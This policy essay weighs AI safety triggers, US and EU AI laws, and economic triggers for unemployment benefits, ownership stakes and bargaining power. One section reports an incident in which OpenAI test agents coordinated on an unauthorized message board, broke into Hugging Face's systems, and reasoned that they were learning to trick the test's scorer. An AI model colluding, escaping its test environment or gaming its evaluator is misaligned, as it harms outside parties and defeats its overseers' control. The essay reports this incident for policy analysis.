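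A commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the fast pace may not last. But even a temporary burst matters for a trigger, because if AI reaches the dangerous level during the burst, the safeguard will be late whatever the long-run average. A company that isn't sure of *D* should therefore plan for the shortest doubling time it considers reasonably likely.

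### A break-in before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was still testing AI agents it had developed when they got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests were meant to measure how well several models could find and exploit security flaws.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the period from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they most often explained this as a way to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

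OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule that applied only to released models would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, though an Axios headline reads *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Greenblatt, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

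The case also exposes a gap in the simple if-then scheme, in which a company tests first and adds safeguards if the result is worrying. To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, which sometimes means removing restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that the models were operating with reduced safeguards. So the safeguards around the test, such as isolating and monitoring the agents, have to work before the company knows whether its model is dangerous. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it only after the agents had broken in.

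The break-in was far smaller than the catastrophes Karnofsky describes, and one incident can't establish how often such break-ins happen. The investigation was also narrow. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). Under the agreement with OpenAI, they examined how the agents behaved but did not judge how well the company's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went.

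### What the laws require beforehand

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act put some duties on developers before any harm occurs and others only after an incident. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes these laws for readers who work at AI companies. The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign it have to prove compliance another way.

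| Law | Before any harm | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Publish a more detailed framework than California requires | Report within 72 hours |
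| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Define risk levels; test models, usually with outside evaluators; protect the weights | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the California law, large developers choose their own capability thresholds and describe their own safeguards. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the state has little to enforce if those promises are weak. Violations may also be hard to find. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

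The European rules are more specific about preparation. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. As METR notes, companies must also define at least one measurable level of risk that the model has not yet reached, so they always have to set the next threshold in advance. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

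These rules may not have covered OpenAI's prototype, though. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. California's summaries cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, but their quality depends on the company's own assessment.

Incident reports can help other companies prevent the same accident and give regulators evidence for better rules, but they can't prevent the incident they describe. California's 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a shorter deadline would not have produced an early warning while OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

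### Acting on thin evidence

An early trigger makes companies pay for safeguards before anyone can be sure they're needed. People who want AI policy to wait for firmer evidence argue that rules written for imagined dangers can block useful products and still miss the real ones. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism, writing in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that nobody knows how large the risks are and that today's tests and safeguards could look badly designed within a year or two. None of the six candidate tripwires had an in-depth public study behind it when Karnofsky proposed them.

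More research may not settle the question in time. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its assessments of biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't establish that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If capability doubles every four months, an eight-month trial ends with evidence about a model only a quarter as capable as the newest one.

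An actual attack would be much clearer evidence, but waiting for one means giving up the chance to prevent it. Karnofsky also points out that AI companies don't wait for consensus or a full cost-benefit analysis before building larger systems, so they shouldn't wait for either before planning safeguards. The case for acting early is strong when the first incident could be a catastrophe, but much weaker for harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky concedes in his primer that noticing and reacting may work better for those.

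Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. A regulator could require safeguards only after tests show that a model is dangerous, or it could require them until the company shows that the model isn't. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is ambiguous, in which case the first lets the company go ahead and the second doesn't. Anthropic moved to the second approach in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that its models were far enough from its thresholds.

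Regulators can also make measures stricter as the evidence of danger gets stronger. Weak evidence might lead only to more testing and closer monitoring, while stronger evidence could delay a release. If the dangerous capability never arrives, skeptics will have had to accept little more than the tests.

Thin evidence can justify caution and still make it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic was willing to apply safeguards while it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. Legislators therefore have reason to decide beforehand which test results will count, since a company has a strong incentive to dispute the meaning of a result that threatens to delay its valuable product.

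### Why unemployment can't be the warning

A company can check whether a model has 41% of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a weapon, but no unemployment rate corresponds to that level. AI raises unemployment only when many employers use it in place of workers. A catastrophe may take only one model and one user, or a model that no customer has ever used. OpenAI's prototype had no customers when it attacked Hugging Face. The investigators examined a period of only one week, which is shorter than the gap between monthly unemployment reports, and official statistics also lag behind the events they record.

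Lowering the unemployment threshold wouldn't help. Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so a low threshold would tighten AI safety rules then, even if nobody had built a dangerous model. During a boom, the rules could stay loose while a laboratory trained one.

A falling labor share could still justify stricter testing of AI that the economy depends on, but only in addition to what the capability triggers require. Some useful measures of output also exist inside AI companies. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could fit two years of AI progress into one. The company could detect that internally before its models had put anyone outside the company out of work.

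## How late economic triggers fire, and which benefits can wait

Unemployment figures come too late to warn of a dangerous AI model, but they may be good enough to start a benefit, because a household can often recover from a late payment. The delay would depend on the indicator, the threshold and the speed of the office that sends the money. American politicians and AI companies proposed at least six economic triggers in 2026, and none is law.

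### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | What must happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment near 10%, then above historical peaks | Longer unemployment insurance, then lasting income support and new taxes |
| OpenAI's safety net | "AI-driven disruption" passes thresholds not yet defined | More cash, training and wage insurance |
| Alex Bores's AI Dividend | Falling labor force participation, squeezed wages, or productivity growth without job growth | Direct payments, training and public oversight of AI |
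| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee's bill | Unemployment above 5% on a broad measure | A higher tax on AI, which pays for public-interest jobs |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies must put employment first |

Anthropic also has a tier for unemployment near 5%, but that is an ordinary rate, so the measures in it need no trigger. A legislature would have to define the two higher thresholds more precisely. It would need to decide whether a single month at "about 10%" is enough, and whether the historical peak means the 10.8% of 1982, the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933.

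Two of the plans give no numbers. OpenAI's safety net is a single entry in its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, and the company calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, proposed the AI Dividend while running for Congress. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), it would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The three indicators Bores lists in *AI Is Moving Fast* would pick up people who take a pay cut or stop looking for work, whom the unemployment rate misses. Bores wants real-world conditions, not political discretion, to start the program, but until someone puts a number on a "sustained" decline, politicians will have to decide when one has happened.

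The House bill is much more exact. Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs introduced it as H.R. 10044 on August 6, and the official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that it was referred to two committees. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) explains that a large AI company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens it processes (the small units of text that models read and write) or 3% of its AI revenue. PRIA, a service that tracks bills, says in its summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, that these rates apply while the U-4 rate is at or below 5% and increase when U-4 is higher. U-4 counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them.

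Companies would pay the tax in H.R. 10044 from the beginning, so the trigger only changes the rate. When unemployment rose, the government would already know who owes the tax and how to collect it. The jobs would take longer to create, because a new Work Protection Administration would first have to award grants to states, schools and nonprofits, which would then have to hire people for work such as child care and home building.

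Senator Ron Wyden released a draft bill on October 23, with three Democratic cosponsors, that would extend unemployment benefits when unemployment is high. Benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, compared with up to 26 now, but the bill is unlikely to pass a Senate where Democrats are the minority (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It builds on a 2025 bill that would add 13 weeks to the regular 26 when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 5.5%, 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5% (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*).

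Senator Brian Schatz's trigger, described in Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), would make grant programs, loan programs and regulators prioritize the effect of their decisions on employment. It would not pay anyone directly.

### Where the lag comes from

The American unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask what people did in one week, usually the one containing the 12th. A person who worked on Monday of that week and lost the job on Tuesday counts as employed for the month. Someone without a job counts as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks.

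The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the national unemployment rate about three weeks after the survey week, usually on the first Friday of the next month. State figures follow about two weeks later.

Most triggers then average several months, to avoid reacting to a sampling error. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 6% in one month and stays there. The three-month average is 4.7% in the first month, 5.3% in the second and 6% in the third, so it takes two extra months to reach a threshold of 5.5%. Rules that require several consecutive periods above the threshold add more delay. If the same jump came in March, the average for the first quarter would be only 4.7%, and the two quarters above 5.5% that Schatz's trigger requires would be April to June and July to September. The government would publish the last of those figures in October, seven months after the jump.

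After the trigger fires, sending the money can still take weeks under an existing program and months under a new one.

To see how these delays add up, suppose AI layoffs begin in January 2028, when unemployment has been steady at 4.4%, and the rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points every month. The 5.5% rule in the 2025 bill is in force, and the extra weeks of benefits start in the third week after the week the figures come out, as in today's program. A laid-off worker lives in a state that pays 26 weeks of regular benefits after an unpaid first week.

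| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 14 | The worker loses her job, late in the January survey week |
| March 3 | The February rate comes out, the first to count her as unemployed |
| July 22 | Her regular benefits end |
| August 4 | Firing: the July figures bring the three-month average to 5.6% |
| August 20 | Delivery: the extra weeks become payable |
| About August 28 | She receives her first extra payment, for the week just ended |

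The whole process takes more than seven months, mostly because the threshold is a full point above where unemployment began. The monthly rate doesn't pass 5.5% until June, and better statistics would not shorten that wait. Averaging then adds a month, publication about three weeks, and the start rule about two more weeks. On the same path, a state using the 6.5% threshold in current law would wait until January 2029, and unemployment would not reach 10% until April 2030.

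The worker's regular benefits begin within weeks of the layoff because their trigger is the loss of her own job, which her state can confirm with one employer. The late national trigger therefore leaves her without benefits for only the four weeks between July 22 and August 20, not for seven months. In a state that pays just 12 weeks of regular benefits, as a few do, the gap would be 18 weeks.

### Extended Benefits from 2008 to 2012

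Extended Benefits, the program that gave California's workers extra weeks in 2020, is the best test of an economic trigger because it has been through several recessions. A state can enter the program in three ways:

- **Insured rate with a lookback.** This is the test that California met in 2020: the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits is at least 5%, and at least 120% of its earlier level. It applies in every state.
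- **Insured rate alone.** The same share reaches 6%, with no comparison to earlier years. States may choose to add this rule.
- **Total unemployment with a lookback.** The ordinary unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months, and is at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the two previous years. States may choose to add this rule too. It pays 13 extra weeks, or 20 once the rate reaches 8%.

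The recession that began in December 2007 exposed the weakness of the insured rate, which leaves out the many jobless people who never qualify for benefits and those who have used up their regular benefits. Most states had not adopted the rule based on total unemployment, partly because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. At the end of 2008, with national unemployment above 7%, only a handful of states had Extended Benefits turned on. Congress had created a separate emergency program that June rather than wait for the triggers.

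The stimulus law of February 2009 temporarily had the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits, and many states then added the rule based on total unemployment. At the peak, a worker in a badly hit state could draw 99 weeks of benefits: 26 regular, 53 from the emergency program and 20 from Extended Benefits. But Congress had to vote repeatedly to keep the emergency weeks going. The Office of Senator Bennet (2024) notes that Congress once let the expanded benefits lapse with unemployment near 10%.

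Extended Benefits didn't need those votes to continue, but its lookback rule required unemployment to be at least a tenth higher than in earlier years. By late 2010 unemployment had been high for so long that states were about to fail this test and lose the extra weeks of benefits. Congress let them compare the current rate with the past three years instead of two, which postponed the problem until 2012. California dropped out of the program in May of that year with unemployment near 11%, because the rate was no longer a tenth higher than in early 2009. By the autumn almost every state had dropped out, though national unemployment was still around 8%.

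Anthropic says the program's triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across the states. The record supports that criticism. It also shows that the triggers can switch off too soon, a fault that a uniform national trigger could share.

### How the Sahm Rule compares

The Sahm Rule needs only a rise of half a percentage point in the average unemployment rate, so it can fire while the rate is still low. The 2025 bill uses the same test on the national rate as one of its triggers for extra benefits. In the worked example, the test would fire on May 5, and the extra weeks of benefits would be available two months before the worker needed them.

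For a rough comparison with the other thresholds, the table applies each condition to the national monthly rates from the last long recession, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them today.

| Condition | First month that meets it | Months after December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month average half a point above its recent low (Sahm Rule) | February 2008 | 2 |
| Three-month average of 5.5% (2025 bill) | July 2008 | 7 |
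| Above 5.5% for two quarters (Schatz) | December 2008 | 12 |
| Three-month average of 8.5% (longest benefits in the 2025 bill) | April 2009 | 16 |
| 10% in any month | October 2009 | 22 |
| Three-month average of 10% | Never | |

The last line is sensitive to revisions. The Bureau first reported unemployment of 10.2% for October 2009 and later lowered the figure to 10.0%. On the numbers available at the time, the three-month average reached exactly 10.0% when the November figure was published on December 4, 2009, so the trigger would just have fired. A law with a threshold this close to the likely peak should specify whether initial or revised figures count.

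The Sahm Rule's speed makes it somewhat less accurate, as its false alarm in 2024 showed. But a false alarm costs little when it triggers extra weeks of unemployment benefits, because only people who have used up their regular benefits can draw them, and there are fewer such people in a healthy economy. Sending a check to every household on the same signal would cost much more.

A slow change is harder for the rule to detect. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the Sahm Rule would never fire, because the rate would never be half a point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment would rise from 4% to 5.6% in four years without triggering it. The 2025 bill's separate 5.5% threshold would catch this case.

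### When the jobs don't come back

A lookback makes sense for recessions because it directs money to states where unemployment has recently risen and keeps a state with chronically high unemployment from drawing emergency help forever. It also rests on the assumption that high unemployment no longer calls for extra help once it stops rising.

Permanent displacement would break that assumption. Suppose unemployment has been 5% for years, jumps to 9% in January 2028 and stays there. The Sahm Rule switches off in the spring of 2029, once the low of the previous twelve months is 9%. The Extended Benefits rule for total unemployment switches off a year later, when the rate is no longer at least 10% above its level in either of the previous two years. Both rules switch off even though unemployment is still 9%. Only a trigger with a fixed threshold, such as 5.5%, and no comparison with past rates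 stays on.

The 2025 bill would remove the lookback from the insured rate and count people on extended benefits as well as regular ones. It would also end a rule that keeps a state out of the program for at least 13 weeks after it drops out. These changes would fix much of what went wrong in 2012.

The unemployment rate can also fall without anyone finding a job. If 10 of 100 people in the labor force are unemployed and four of them stop looking, the rate drops from 10% to 6 out of 96, or 6.3%, below the 6.5% threshold in current law. U-4, the measure in H.R. 10044, would stay at 10% if all four said they had stopped because there was no work for them. It would exclude anyone who gave another reason, such as going back to school or retiring early. Bores's participation trigger would include these people, but participation also falls as a population ages, so the threshold would have to allow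 for that.

A worker can run out of benefits even while the trigger stays on. Under the 2025 bill, someone who lost a job in January 2028 and never found another would use up the 78 weeks of benefits in the summer of 2029. Anthropic therefore distinguishes a temporary shock, after which support can end, from a lasting fall in demand for human work, which needs permanent support. In the second case, it would move payments toward a common floor, because paying people for years based on their former earnings becomes hard to justify.

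When a trigger fires, nobody may know whether a temporary downturn or a lasting loss of jobs has begun. A legislature can therefore make support continue until a recovery condition is met, such as working-age employment returning to its earlier level. An expiry date would force a decision while the evidence was still unclear.

### The case for general unemployment insurance

Some labor economists would skip AI triggers and repair the existing safety net now. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening it for people who lose a job "for any reason". Laid-off workers have the same needs whether they lost their jobs to a language model, a recession or a factory move.

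General insurance also avoids having to prove why a worker lost their job. OpenAI's thresholds refer to "AI-driven disruption", and Wyden's bill would create Transition Wages to support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, but an employer may cut staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates at once, and may prefer to mention only one. Officials who demand proof could turn away people who need help, and accepting every claim would in effect create a general benefit.

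The strongest point in favor of this view, as in the worked example, is that regular unemployment insurance responds to each person's layoff, so its speed doesn't depend on national statistics. Wyden's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028 and would abolish unpaid waiting weeks. With those changes, a national trigger could be half a year late before a typical worker noticed.

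*Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that unemployment insurance was designed to replace income temporarily, not to carry an economy through structural change. It also does little for people who have never had a job. The 2025 bill would pay new entrants and the self-employed a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week. That is a little under $1,100 a month, or about a third of the $3,000 a month that the household in the earlier illustration lost.

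GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends both strengthening unemployment insurance and designing labor policies that can grow with AI's effects, which seems right. Better general insurance would make an AI-specific trigger unnecessary for the first year or so of lost wages, which is where most current proposals would spend their money. It would not determine what to pay people whose occupation has permanently disappeared, or give anyone a share in the companies that gained from AI.

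### Benefits that can start late

Extra weeks of income support can start late with little harm if regular benefits cover the wait. Households that run out of money sooner can bear less delay, because evictions and damage to health are hard to repair. A legislature can therefore choose the threshold by working backward from the date regular benefits end. If they last 26 weeks, the trigger must fire and the money must start within 26 weeks of the first large layoffs. In the worked example, the Sahm Rule meets that deadline and the 5.5% threshold narrowly misses it.

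Income support loses some of its value if it comes late, even with full back pay. People who get benefits during a slump spend them, which helps keep others in work. *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, by the worker advocacy group NELP, estimates that each dollar of benefits produces $1.90 of economic growth. Back pay that arrives after the recovery can compensate recipients, but it comes too late to save businesses that closed for lack of customers.

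Public jobs can also start late, but they take longer to set up than a cash benefit. A state can pay an unemployed worker next week, but a new child care center needs a building, a manager and trained staff. H.R. 10044 would partly address this delay by running a small program from the start and expanding it as unemployment rose.

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a lower-paid job, can only partly wait. Back pay could make up the lost wages in full, but the top-up is also meant to encourage people to take the new job, so they need to be promised it before they decide. Unemployment figures don't record this loss, since the person is working, so the trigger should be the individual's pay cut rather than a national rate.

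### Ownership has to start early

A capital account is an investment account that the government opens and funds for a citizen. The United States has begun opening them for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic puts the accounts in its lowest tier because, "for the intervention to matter, it must start before disruption is visible".

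Accounts funded early cost the government less because the deposits have time to compound. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $5,000 deposited today is worth about $9,800 in ten years. If the government waits ten years and wants each person to have the same $9,800, it must deposit the whole amount itself. Late accounts are still possible, but in this example they cost the public nearly twice as much, and the government must pay for them when it also has to support people without work.

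Early accounts can't replace income support. At the same 7%, the current federal deposit of $1,000 for each eligible newborn would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, roughly one month of the illustrative household's lost wages. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. According to Anthropic, they can also currently hold only index funds, not stakes in AI companies, so their owners could miss much of the growth that the accounts are meant to share.

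Public stakes in the companies have the same timing problem, and their price can move much faster. Bores proposes that the government take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a share costs $100 now and the warrant sets a price of $300. If the share never passes $300, the warrant is worthless and the company has given up almost nothing. If the share reaches $1,000, the government can buy it for $300, while a government that had waited until then would have to pay the full $1,000.

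Insurance is a better argument than profit for the government to buy shares in AI companies early. Today's share price already reflects what investors expect, and the companies could fall short. But a stake would gain value if AI companies prosper, which may also be when many workers lose their income. The insurance is imperfect because AI companies could become very valuable without replacing many workers, and employers could replace workers with free models from developers in which the government owns nothing.

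A government could also take shares without paying for them. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part-ownership of the three companies. The tax would take half of each company whatever the share price, so waiting wouldn't raise the cost to the treasury. But it would give the owners more to lose, and so more reason to fight the tax. Bores is talking more about political power than about prices when he says he expects that demanding a stake after the companies "have already captured the value" will be far harder than arranging one now.

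### Measures that slow displacement

Tax credits for keeping workers and rules that limit how fast companies can replace them are useful only while the workers still have their jobs. These measures are distributive because they protect livelihoods, but starting them late makes them almost as ineffective as a late safeguard against weapons.

Anthropic's framework puts tax credits for companies that retrain and redeploy their staff in the 5% tier and would start them now. Rules to manage the pace of displacement would wait until unemployment was near 10%. In the last long recession, unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, when employers had already made nearly all of the job cuts, so a rule that began then would have protected almost nobody. Such a rule could protect more people if AI displacement continued for years after the rate passed 10%, since nine in ten workers would still have jobs.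 But the people already out of work would have taken the long-lasting losses in pay that follow a mass layoff, and wages and workers' bargaining power may weaken even before unemployment rises.

Starting early also has drawbacks. Anthropic cites evidence that payments to keep workers on can prop up unproductive companies, and warns that some tools suited to a short shock would do harm in a lasting one by tying income more tightly to employment. If most displaced workers would soon have found better jobs, slowing the change makes everyone a little poorer without any benefit. A company that slows down alone also loses business to those that don't, so Anthropic wants any rules that slow the change to cover the whole field.

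The tax in H.R. 10044 avoids some of this difficulty because it begins at a low rate before any surge in layoffs. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax break companies get when they automate. But a 2% or 3% tax is unlikely to change many decisions when AI costs far less than the worker it replaces, and the rate would be highest after unemployment had risen, when there were fewer jobs left to save.

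An employer's plan to cut jobs or hours may be a better trigger for these measures. American law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so officials learn of it while the workers still have their jobs. Another model is work sharing, in which a company cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. The 2025 bill would require every state to offer it, including to workers who lose up to 80% of their hours. Support would start when an employer applied, regardless of the national unemployment rate.

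## What bargaining power is, and why late promises depend on it

A benefit can safely start late only if someone will pay it when the trigger fires. Under Premise 3, the chance of payment depends on the public's bargaining power, meaning whether the public can still replace the people who would have to pay or withhold something they need.

### Who needs what from whom

Bargaining power depends on what each side would lose if cooperation stopped. A strike that costs an employer 100,000 a day gives the employer a good reason to settle. If machines can do nine-tenths of the work, the same strike may cost only 10,000 a day, while the strikers lose as much pay as before. Each source of bargaining power depends on the other side needing something in particular.

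| What people can do | Who needs what from them |
|---|---|
| Stop working | Employers need their labor to produce goods and services |
| Stop paying taxes or obeying rules | Governments need their money, and need most of them to comply without force |
| Vote rulers out | Elected rulers need their votes to stay in office |
| Refuse to fight, or revolt | Rulers need soldiers and police who follow orders, and a population that doesn't rise up |

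*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these. It notes that even tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. Consumers also have some power, because a boycott withholds money that a company needs, but most people's spending money comes from their wages.

A group's bargaining power depends on others needing that group in particular. A government funded by oil revenue needs less from its own taxpayers, and an employer that can hire abroad needs less from local workers.

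Voting differs from the other sources of bargaining power because a ruler's need for votes comes from a rule, not from anything the voters produce. The rule works only if rulers who lose elections leave. They often leave because officials and soldiers would stop obeying them if they stayed, so the power to vote partly depends on the power to refuse orders.

Owners can also share out of sympathy, but sympathy does not give the recipients bargaining power. A rich person may support people who can do nothing in return, as parents support small children. If the sympathy ends, the recipients have no way to make the support continue.

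A legal right is also different from bargaining power. A law can entitle a laid-off worker to 3,000 a month, but a legislature can repeal it, and a judge who orders payment relies on officials to carry out the order. Still, legal rights often outlast the power that won them, sometimes by generations, which is the best reason to doubt premise 3. Such rights are least secure when the people who must pay can change the law and would gain a lot by doing so.

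### Why people doubt a promise made under pressure

A *commitment problem* arises when nobody believes a promise because the person making it will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote. They did so even though they expected the new voters to tax them, and it would seem cheaper to calm unrest with money and keep power.

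Their model has two players, a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority. Each year has the same steps:

1. Both sides learn whether the poor could gain from a revolt. Usually they couldn't, but with probability *q* a shock such as a recession or a lost war gives them the chance.
2. The elite either give the poor the vote for good, or keep power and decide how much to pay them that year.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds. It destroys part of the country's wealth, gives the rest to the poor and leaves the elite with nothing.
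4. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax as high as they can without driving the rich into untaxed activity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four poor people for every rich one. A poor person earns 10 a year and a rich person earns 85. The highest workable tax would raise a poor person's income to 16, and a revolt would raise it to 14. People value income a year from now at 90% of the same income today.

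When revolt is possible, the elite can pay the full 6 that year and promise to continue. But both sides know the payments will stop when the danger passes and resume only if it returns. The offer gives a poor person an average income of 16 − 5.4 × (1 − *q*) over all future years, with later income discounted.

| Chance of a threat in any later year (*q*) | Average yearly value of the elite's offer | Better than revolt (14)? |
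|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0 | Yes |
| 80% | 14.9 | Yes |
| 10% | 11.1 | No |
| 0% | 10.6 | No |

If the threat of revolt is frequent, the poor can rely on the payments because the elite will keep needing to make them. If it is rare, even the most the elite can offer in the current year isn't enough, and they can prevent a revolt only by giving the poor the vote, and with it control of future taxes. The vote is worth 16 a year to a poor person. It costs a rich person 24 a year, but a revolt would cost all 85.

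A well-organized public may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programs without real democracy. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote.

The outcome is less clear for middle values of *q*, because people who expect to win the vote in the next crisis may accept temporary payments in this one. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the model's main proposition. In the example with a 10% chance, revolt is better even for people who expect to win the vote in the next crisis, since waiting would be worth about 13.4 a year.

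### How well the history fits

Britain passed the Reform Act of 1832 after years of riots, and the act of 1867 after a riot in London's Hyde Park. The second act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. Redistribution followed. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Germany and Sweden became full democracies amid the unrest at the end of the First World War, and major redistribution in Sweden began only after that.

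Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for why elites extended the vote. The first is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elite, but then reform should have come sooner, because people across Europe had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades. The second is that parties were competing for new voters, but the Conservatives' 1867 act added far more voters in the towns than in the counties where they were strong, and they lost the next election. The third is that the middle class wanted workers to vote, but most middle-class politicians did not, because they expected it to cost them money.

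A fourth explanation, from Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), is harder to dismiss. They argue that much of the British elite gained from a wider vote. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by handing out favors. With more voters, favors became too expensive, and politicians had to offer things that helped everyone, such as clean water and sewers. Wealthy townspeople wanted these because cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, while poor relief fell after 1832. One would not expect this pattern if the elite were making concessions to avoid a revolution.

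Lizzeri and Persico consider their explanation compatible with a threat of revolt, but it offers little reassurance about a benefit for people displaced by AI. A sewer in a poor district protected rich families from disease, but a monthly payment to an unemployed person does much less for an owner who doesn't need that person as a worker or customer.

According to detailed studies of the 1832 act, the threat of revolt contributed to its passage. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies before the 1831 election. They found that the violence affected the election and that the result was essential to the reform. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), they studied a House of Commons vote in March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation, political self-interest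 and, to some extent, urban violence influenced it, but rural violence did not. In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the speeches they used as evidence, which were by Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform.

The evidence from imperial Russia is similarly mixed. When the tsar set up local assemblies in 1864, peasants got fewer seats in districts with more frequent unrest, as the model predicts. But Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that later redistribution did not follow the pattern expected if the seats had served to guarantee it.

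The broadest test of this theory is also the least favorable to it. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined democratization from 1800 to 2015. Popular mobilization appeared in at least three-quarters of cases, but only about 5% probably fit the full account, in which an elite gives up power to guarantee redistribution and so prevents a revolution. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest example. In about 74% of cases, rulers' mistakes helped bring about democracy. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet, for instance, called a referendum he was sure he would win and lost it.

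Treisman's finding weakens the model as an account of history. Rulers seldom hand over power as a calculated guarantee, so the public may wait a long time for one to do so. The finding is weaker evidence against premise 3, because many of the mistakes mattered only when people could take advantage of them. The most common mistake, in about 26% of cases, was alienating the army or security services. Another, in about 12%, was neglecting repression or surveillance that would have weakened the opposition. A ruler with automated forces and surveillance would be less likely to make either mistake.

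### A benefit promised for after automation

Suppose a legislature promises in 2027 to support displaced workers once unemployment reaches 10%, and unemployment reaches that trigger in 2032. The model is useful for judging that promise only to the extent that its assumptions fit this new case.

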